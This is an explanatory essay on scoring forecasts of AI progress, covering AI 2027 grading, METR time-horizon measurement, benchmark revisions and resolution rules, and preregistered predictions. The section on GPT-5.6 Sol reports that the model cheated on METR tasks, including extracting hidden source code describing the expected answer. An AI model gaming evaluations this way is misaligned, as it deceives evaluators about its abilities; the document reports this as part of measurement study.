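Six months after the first grading, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Faster progress may explain part of the increase, but they had also changed which predictions they graded. They removed those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and a lack of data led them to stop grading one about a Chinese company's computing power. They also split their uplift estimate into one for publicly available AI and one for the companies' internal models.

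Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, since a benchmark target from 2025 is little help in judging progress in 2026. But it also removed the miss on SWE-bench Verified from the average. The computing predictions had mostly been on schedule, so removing them may have had the opposite effect on the average. Readers have to combine both gradings to get the scenario's full track record, and they can't tell from the two headline figures how much AI progress sped up.

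The team reported its failures along with the better grade. Its largest numerical error was in its forecast of public concern, which had not risen in the survey the team used. The team suspected it had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team said this had apparently not happened.

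### Claims that grading cannot settle

The authors say they filled *AI 2027* with specific predictions so that they could later compare it with events and adjust their forecasts. The scenario doesn't have to be right for this, but events must resemble it closely enough for the authors to estimate how far events are behind its timeline.

It is harder to say when the scenario would count as wrong. In July 2025 an outsider argued in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that AI agents were already behind. The team replied in the discussion there that its members' median dates were all later than 2027, roughly between 2028 and 2033. One of the scenario's authors explained under *My AI predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of forecasts, that the story had been at about his 80th percentile for speed. He had thought there was about an 80% chance of slower progress, so progress at 65% of the scenario's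 pace did not surprise him.

This is a fair account of what he believed, but many readers took the title as a prediction. A single storyline cannot be given a Brier score, and events can move much more slowly than it describes without counting against authors who expected that. They have also published probabilities for particular milestones. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, for example, was 2030. Those forecasts can be scored, but most of them not for several years.

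The scenario's most disputed claims are about 2027 and later years. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly could have predicted similar benchmark scores and revenue for 2025, so the first grading did little to test those claims. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that even at the end of 2026 they would probably not be highly confident about whether the leap to superintelligence would begin in 2027.

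Their main milestone, the "automated coder", is also hard to observe. They define it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to guess what it would do.

The August model estimates this date partly from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo assumed that programmers now work at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to 20 times the unaided speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would come in about May 2028. But a METR study found that programmers work at only 1.04 to 1.2 times their unaided speed, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 times.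 With the other assumptions unchanged, a present speed of 1.2 times moves the date to about May 2029, and 4 times moves it to about September 2027. People who disagree this much about the present speed may also disagree about whether AI has reached the milestone.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating the date, based on programming speed, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same answer. However, he had chosen the assumptions for all three. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. They could guard against this by having different people choose the values for each method and record them before running the model.

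In the same update, the team made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. It had not been clear about this before, and only some members had been assuming it. If governments or companies slow AI down, as OpenAI did for some of its own training in 2026, the team can reasonably say that the condition was not met, and the forecasts would then be impossible to score. Many people worried about AI are hoping for such a slowdown.

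### The 2026 survey

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The AI Futures Project said that registering forecasts and comparing them with events had been useful. Entries closed on 25 January. The questions cover all of 2026, so a final leaderboard cannot appear before 2027.

Some participants have already begun checking their forecasts. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon measured in 2026 would be 24 hours at a 50% success rate. Less than two months later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she had decided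 that this was wrong, but she explains in *Hurtling through 2026* that the case turned out to be less clear than she had thought.

Traders on Manifold are betting on one of the survey's questions, how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. An undated copy of the market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, shows a 70% chance of a doubling time below four and a half months. The rules allow for METR switching to a comparable new set of tasks before the end of the year, which may prove necessary because time horizons become harder to measure as AI models improve.

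## Benchmarks that stop working before the forecast is due

Resolution criteria usually name a measurement and the organisation that publishes it. If that organisation changes its tests or stops publishing before the question closes, even a carefully written question can become hard to judge. This happens often in forecasting AI progress, because test-makers have to replace tasks once AI models can do nearly all of them. In 2026 the problem affected METR's time horizon, which several forecasting questions depend on.

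### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

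p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/b). If h is 16 hours and b is 0.85, for example, the 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, are close to these.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, it needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, but The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent goes from always failing one of those five to always solving it, its success rate on the group rises by 20 percentage points. On the curve above, a rise from 50% to 70% at a given length multiplies the implied horizon by about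 2.7. METR fits the curve to all the tasks together, which reduces the effect, but very few other tasks constrain the curve at that length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, found that taking people's failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so this error matters less for questions about the rate of progress than for questions about a particular horizon.

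### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

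| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

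Traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* were forecasting the longest horizon "as measured by METR". An undated copy of the market shows a 34% chance of more than 24 hours. Sol did not pass 24 hours by METR's standard method but did by both of the others, so the outcome depends on which method counts. A 34% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.12 if the answer is "no" and 0.44 if it is "yes". METR adds a horizon to its tracker only once it has an estimate it can stand behind, and in mid-August the tracker still had no entry for Sol. If a question accepts any METR publication, someone has to choose among three numbers, a dispute that naming the tracker as the source would avoid.

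### The panel question that depends on METR

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the median expert expected about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019 and much slower than the doubling every 89 days it had measured since 2024.

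On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Later results depend on which models METR evaluates and when, as well as on AI progress. METR says it may skip releases because of limited capacity, and that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A model released in mid-December could have the longest horizon but still be unmeasured on the 31st.

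The table shows how much this matters for the median expert and for an imaginary colleague who forecast 7 hours. The penalty for a median forecast is half its distance from the outcome. The 5-hour and 8-hour figures are invented.

| What METR publishes by the end of 2026 | Outcome | Penalty for 3.4 hours | Penalty for 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing higher than Mythos Preview | 3.1 hours | 0.15 | 1.95 |
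| A better model on the existing tasks | 5 hours | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A better model on new, longer tasks | 8 hours | 2.30 | 0.50 |

The same progress in AI could produce any of these rows. METR did change its tasks before the deadline. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. If the rules of a question asked in April don't provide for new tasks, someone has to decide whether a result on those tasks answers it.

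People close to these questions had foreseen the risk. An informal poll of 12 METR employees, quoted under Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, but respondents were told to assume that METR would still report a comparable measure. On Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which concerns the 80% horizon, one trader said he would bet on the question being void.

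Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours passed that market's three-hour threshold by only six minutes. METR (2026) had corrected a modelling mistake in March, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A later 20% correction to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would reduce it to about 2.5 hours, below the threshold. A question writer therefore needs to state whether the question resolves on the first published figure or the one that stands when the question closes.

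### Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

A benchmark can also fail because its problems are flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that appeared in both the 2025 forecasting survey and *AI 2027*. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

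That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed those 82 because of their tests would score 84%. The survey's median forecast was 88%, so some of the forecasters' apparent overoptimism about AI may have come from not knowing that the tests were faulty. Correcting their scores would require knowing how models would have done on repaired tests.

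The tests were also too lenient in places. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog cites METR's finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Under the maintainers' review, Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes.

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark and left 43 of the original 50 in the hardest tier. Removing problems can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. A model that had solved 20 of the 50 would have scored 40%, but if it had failed all seven removed problems, its score would become 47%. A question with a 45% threshold would then have opposite answers on the two versions. The correction also makes it harder to interpret the 2025 survey's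 nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath, because both the forecast and the outcome refer to the uncorrected benchmark.

### Choosing a rule for revisions

The choice of rule can change a question's answer. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, removing 15 tasks and changing 53 (METR 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Suppose a question had asked whether any model released by the end of August 2025 would have a 50% horizon of at least three hours. GPT-5 had the longest horizon of the models METR had measured from that period, so the answer would be no under the old task set and yes under the new one.

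| Rule | Answer | Brier score for a 20% forecast | Brier score for a 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the original tasks | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Use the latest tasks | Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Void the question | None | None | None |

Keeping the original tasks is fairest to forecasters, who studied those tasks when they made their forecasts, but METR may never run a new model on them. Using the latest tasks makes it more likely that the forecasts can be scored, though it partly rewards people for guessing how METR will revise its benchmark.

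Voiding looks neutral but distorts scores when rapid progress is what breaks the benchmark. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a horizon above 50 hours. If it happens, there is a 75% chance that METR's tasks can't measure it and the question is void. If it doesn't happen, the question always resolves. Among the cases that receive a score, the chance of "yes" is

(0.40 × 0.25) / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60) ≈ 14%

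She believes the probability is 40%, but she gets her best expected score by answering 14%. A reader who takes the 14% as her view of AI progress will be badly misled, and people who correctly expect fast progress will lose credit for many of their successes.

A fallback rule can reduce these problems. Under the rules of the Manifold market on METR's doubling time, a successor counts only if its tasks are of "comparable difficulty" at the same length. Traders could still disagree about what is comparable. METR said its January tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Most traders would probably have called the new set comparable, but the switch would have changed the answer to a question about whether the doubling time was under 100 days.

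A better rule would use the original version of the benchmark if the publisher still reports it. Otherwise, it would use a successor, provided that someone other than the forecasters has checked the conversion from the old scale. It would void the question only if neither option is available. The rule should also specify how to count cheating and how long after the deadline a result may appear. Such rules take little effort to write, but they make questions longer, and question writers cannot foresee every revision.

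### An audit of the public evidence

Converting old scores into new ones takes more data than most benchmarks provide. Costa (2026) examined METR's two sets of tasks as part of a wider audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. He had tried to forecast AI milestones from public records but could not do so without strong assumptions. He then compiled data on 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, and stopped collecting on 12 August 2026. He checked which measurements existed for the same systems, how many came from separate sources, and whether scores stayed on the same scale when a benchmark changed.

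Forecasters often assume that more training computation will produce longer time horizons. To estimate that relationship, they need both figures for the same model, but only seven of the 62 systems had both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no public estimate of training computation, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon. Companies decide what to disclose, so the gaps are not random.

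Seven systems had scores on both versions of METR's tasks. Costa plotted the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A tenfold difference on the old scale corresponds to about a 16-fold difference on the new one (10^1.206), so an analyst who joins the two series will mistake some of the change in scale for progress. With seven systems, the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1, and detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 31 systems.

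Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem within a single version. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Costa also counted 71 quantitative results and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR. By a standard index of concentration, this was equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. These figures somewhat overstate METR's dominance because METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems. That would account for all 52 results, and counting each system once would lower METR's share to about 58%. Costa also chose systems to suit his original forecasting project, so his percentages do not describe AI evaluation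 as a whole. Even so, he is right that a fault in METR's tasks will affect every chart that depends on them, however many of those charts a forecaster uses.

He recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast name the benchmark version, the exact model and software, the computing budget, the sources and any dependence among them. The forecaster should also decide in advance how to test the method against past data.

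### What better measurement would cost

In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, and independent tests of influential models. Nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of AGI's arrival, but the lack of resolved forecasts is less of a problem for narrower questions, since Metaculus had resolved 152 about AI by 2023. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the assumptions in forecasting models, test how much the results depend on them, and compare the predictions with events, as is usual in climate modelling and macroeconomics.

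They also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They favour tests that organisations outside the AI companies run and that either add new problems every month or stay hidden from AI developers. Monthly problems are hard to memorise, but each month's score may be on a slightly different scale. A frozen test set keeps the scale fixed, but models eventually solve nearly all of it, and its problems may leak into training data.

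An organisation could run a frozen set of problems alongside a changing one, but it would have to evaluate every model twice. It would also have to preserve the testing software. When METR moved the same tasks to different software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, although most such differences were within the range of chance. Older models also disappear from public access, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 in January. And a small set gives coarse results. One programming question in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) used 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points.

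Using several indicators protects a forecast against the failure of one, if they don't share a source. But indicators may disagree for good reasons. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR had already put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Both figures could be accurate, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas OpenAI's come from everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research. A question writer who combines the two indicators has to choose their weights in advance, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

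An independent resolver could settle disputes such as the one over Sol's cheating, but would need time, technical knowledge and often access to the model. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Forecasters also have to predict the resolver's judgement as well as the event.

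Graders' judgement will matter more as the tasks become more open-ended. In one of METR's new tasks, AI models design evaluations and METR's employees decide whether the evaluations are useful. So far, the employees have accepted none. The answer to a forecasting question about when they will first accept one could depend on who is grading, and guarding against that would mean paying a second group of specialists to grade the same work.

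## Research papers that record predictions before the results are known

Researchers who run their own experiments can settle the test and the prediction at the same time, whereas anyone who forecasts METR's time horizon depends on tests that METR may change before the question closes. These researchers also usually learn the result within months. Some have predicted how well an AI model will perform when its training ends. Others have asked people to predict a study's findings, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

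### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI had a practical reason to forecast the performance of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Developers can tune a small model by training many versions of it, but they can't do this with a model as large as GPT-4, so they need to know in advance whether settings that work on small models will work on the large one.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. The first concerned the model's loss, which is essentially the logarithmic score of its guesses about the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

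L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came very close to it.

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. For the problems in a group P, it assumed that

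−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, and E_P is the average over the group. The constants α and k were estimated from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

Suppose that the left side is 2.5 for a model with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and 1.5 for one with a thousandth. These values correspond to typical pass rates of 8% and 22%. The tenfold increase in computation multiplied the left side by 0.6, and GPT-4 is three more tenfold increases away. The prediction for GPT-4 is therefore 1.5 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.32, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 72%. (These numbers are invented.)

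OpenAI reported that it registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended, using only information from before training began. It published a chart for the third-easiest of six groups of problems, on which the prediction was very accurate. It described the other five groups in one sentence, saying that the predictions did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of them on the easiest problems.

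Outsiders had to trust OpenAI about much of this because they learned of the predictions and the results at the same time. The charts show computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's because OpenAI kept the actual amount and the model's size secret, citing competition and safety. OpenAI predicted the loss on its internal code, so nobody else could test that prediction. HumanEval is public, but redoing that forecast would require the smaller models' results on each problem.

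OpenAI had a sound reason to leave out the hardest problems, because small models almost never solve them and so provide no pass rate to extrapolate. But those problems would have been the best test of whether the method could predict new abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

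### Formulas that anyone could check

Academics rarely have the money to train a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others, so three combined measures captured about 97% of the variation. The first reflected general ability, the second reasoning and the third programming. A formula then converted a model's three measures into its expected accuracy on a new task:

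expected accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁ to S₃ are the three measures, the β's and α are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1.

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the constants to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. This was not preregistration, because the stronger models' scores already existed. They used three measures partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, and such choices can make a method look better than it is.

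They therefore published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to report four months later how well the formulas worked on new models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas were accurate on four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seem to acquire the ability suddenly as they grow. Two tasks involved arithmetic, one unscrambling words and one answering questions in Persian. On school mathematics problems, the forecasts for models given a simple prompt were "a bit off", in Ruan and colleagues' words, but they followed the general trend and did better than forecasts based on training computation alone.

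Ruan and colleagues graded their own predictions, but they released their formulas, data and code, so a sceptic could repeat the test. The main limitation is that the formulas convert a model's scores on some benchmarks into a score on another, so they need a model that somebody has already built and tested. They cannot predict when a company will build a model that reaches a given score. Ruan and colleagues also reported reasonable forecasts on some newer, harder benchmarks, but they fitted the formulas for those benchmarks after the May release, so the preregistration does not cover those forecasts.

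A more recent example comes from Marin, an open lab that publishes its code, data and mistakes as it works. In May 2026 the computer scientist Percy Liang announced the outcome of a prediction about a large training run in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. According to Liang (2026), the team had preregistered a final loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. If Marin uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with that loss would typically assign a probability of about 10.5% to the correct next piece of text. A summary published with the post reports that the run beat the prediction, meaning that its loss was lower than forecast. A better result than predicted is still a forecasting error, and a single predicted number does not show how large an error the team expected.

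A model's loss is easier to forecast than its usefulness. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that the amount of computation used in a model's initial training now predicts its final performance less well than it once did, because developers train models further afterwards and select their data differently. A lab could therefore predict a model's loss precisely and still be unsure how well the finished model would write software.

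### The METR trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested how much AI helps people who already know their software well. The researchers recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs. Before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI, the developers forecast how long each would take with and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

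The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. These experts received a detailed description of the study, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI.

| Source | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
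| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took longer with it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even the smallest slowdown in that range is far from the forecasts. The experts may have relied on earlier experiments, two of which had found speedups of 21% and 56%. Those experiments used artificial tasks, whereas these developers worked on large projects and had much more knowledge of the projects' unwritten rules than was available to the AI. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar software.

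The forecasts are evidence that informed people expected AI to speed the developers up. Without them, readers could have decided afterwards that the slowdown was obvious. The forecasts also show that the developers misjudged AI in particular, because they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6). After months of using AI, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much faster AI makes them.

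The forecasts also improved the measurement. Before any adjustment, tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average. But the developers' forecasts showed that the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. Estimates made after the work would have been less useful, because a developer who had struggled with a task might have remembered it as harder.

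The experts had a financial reason to be accurate. Most could earn up to $50 and about a third could earn up to $100. For the first group, the payment was

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²))

where the answer is the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is improper, because the payment cannot fall below zero. Suppose an expert thinks the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If she reports the average, 2, she earns nothing either way. If she reports 1, she has an even chance of earning $50. The flaw matters only to people who consider very different results possible. An expert who was sure that the ratio lay between 1 and 2 could do no better than to report her average expectation.

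The trial provides little evidence about which experts forecast well. They all answered one question, and with only 16 developers in the trial, the result depended partly on luck. The paper reports the experts' forecasts by group, so the forecasts didn't affect any individual's public track record.

### When developers refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer AI tools had changed the result. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

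METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

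A forum user's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. In that analysis, AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks but 12% on tasks developers had predicted would go much faster with it. If the withheld tasks were of this kind, including them would have raised the estimate. The comparison also suggests that developers can partly tell where AI will help, even if they exaggerate how much.

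The second trial shows how progress in AI can make forecasts about its effects hard to score. A prediction in July 2025 that METR's next trial would find a speedup of at least 20% would have been scored as wrong, but perhaps only because AI had become too useful for developers to give up. METR is considering alternatives, such as shorter experiments with higher pay or tasks that the researchers choose.

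In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest answers, which METR attributes to their knowing about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. If the only way to resolve the 2027 forecast is to ask people again, respondents who consistently overestimate AI's value will appear to have predicted it well.

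### A pilot study of conditional forecasts

METR has also used forecasts to find out why people disagree. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have grown 4⁶ = 4,096-fold over those six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold a year.

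The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, closing most of the gap. By contrast, both groups thought that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose machine-learning tasks take about a day, would give them little new information. Many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

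These answers suggest which measurement would most help settle the argument. But the experts' figures are puzzling. A person whose estimate rises only from 20% to 20.5% when given the assumption must think either that the assumption will almost certainly come true or that it hardly matters. The medians of eight people's answers don't have to be consistent in this way, so they may not describe what any of the eight believed.

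The superforecasters and experts agreed about the pace of research but not about its consequences. For four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year, the superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. The gap remained wide even when both groups assumed that the pace of progress would triple or increase tenfold.

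METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and some participants may have understood the definitions differently. Scoring will also be difficult, because deciding whether progress tripled would require a panel of experts to compare the economic value of very different models. The forecasts that assume AI succeeds at month-long projects can be scored only if it does.

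### Forecasts as a routine part of social science

Social scientists have a permanent website for collecting forecasts of their results, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting research results*, argued that such forecasts help researchers publish studies that find no effect. An editor may find it dull that a training programme did not raise wages, but if 50 economists had predicted a 10% rise, the result shows that they were wrong. The economist Chris Blattman, who surveyed experts before following up an anti-violence programme, wrote on the platform that their predictions helped show why his findings mattered.

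*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, while expertise in a study's subject made no difference. Forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate. Some people did well across many studies, so forecasting skill seems to persist.

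The 34 projects without results could bias these findings. If researchers are slower to finish or publish studies that find nothing, the true overestimate is probably larger. DellaVigna and Vivalt applied their method to their own research in *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), which was open until 8 August 2025 and invited people to predict the findings about the platform's accuracy.

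The Social Science Prediction Platform also pays a panel of forecasters, open to graduate students, faculty and other researchers. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, members earn $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys, or roughly 15 to 25 projects. That is about $8 to $13 a survey, and several listed surveys take only five or ten minutes. Members who complete a full year and finish in the more accurate half receive another $300. Because half of them win the bonus, they have less reason to gamble on extreme answers than entrants in a contest with one winner, though someone just below the middle might still do so.

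DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the paid panel was more accurate than other forecasters, but that repeat forecasters in general were not. The bonus may have helped, or the panel may have attracted people who were already more careful.

AI could make such forecasts cheaper. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well language models without internet access could predict the results of preregistered economics studies. It reports that their forecasts were generally very accurate, but notes that studies with well-documented plans may be the easiest to predict. If the models are as accurate on other studies, researchers could obtain a forecast before every experiment. However, a model's error would be less convincing evidence than an expert's that a finding surprised people in the field.

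### Preregistration in machine learning

Medical researchers and psychologists increasingly preregister their studies, but the practice is rare in machine learning. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for it in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) considers whether the field should make preregistration compulsory. It describes a procedure in which researchers register their plan on a public platform, follow it as closely as they can and report any departures.

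Recording predictions in advance mainly protects against selective reporting. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a training method, none of which is better than the old one. If each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the team publishes only that variant, it will report an improvement that does not exist, but readers could learn about the other 19 from a registered plan.

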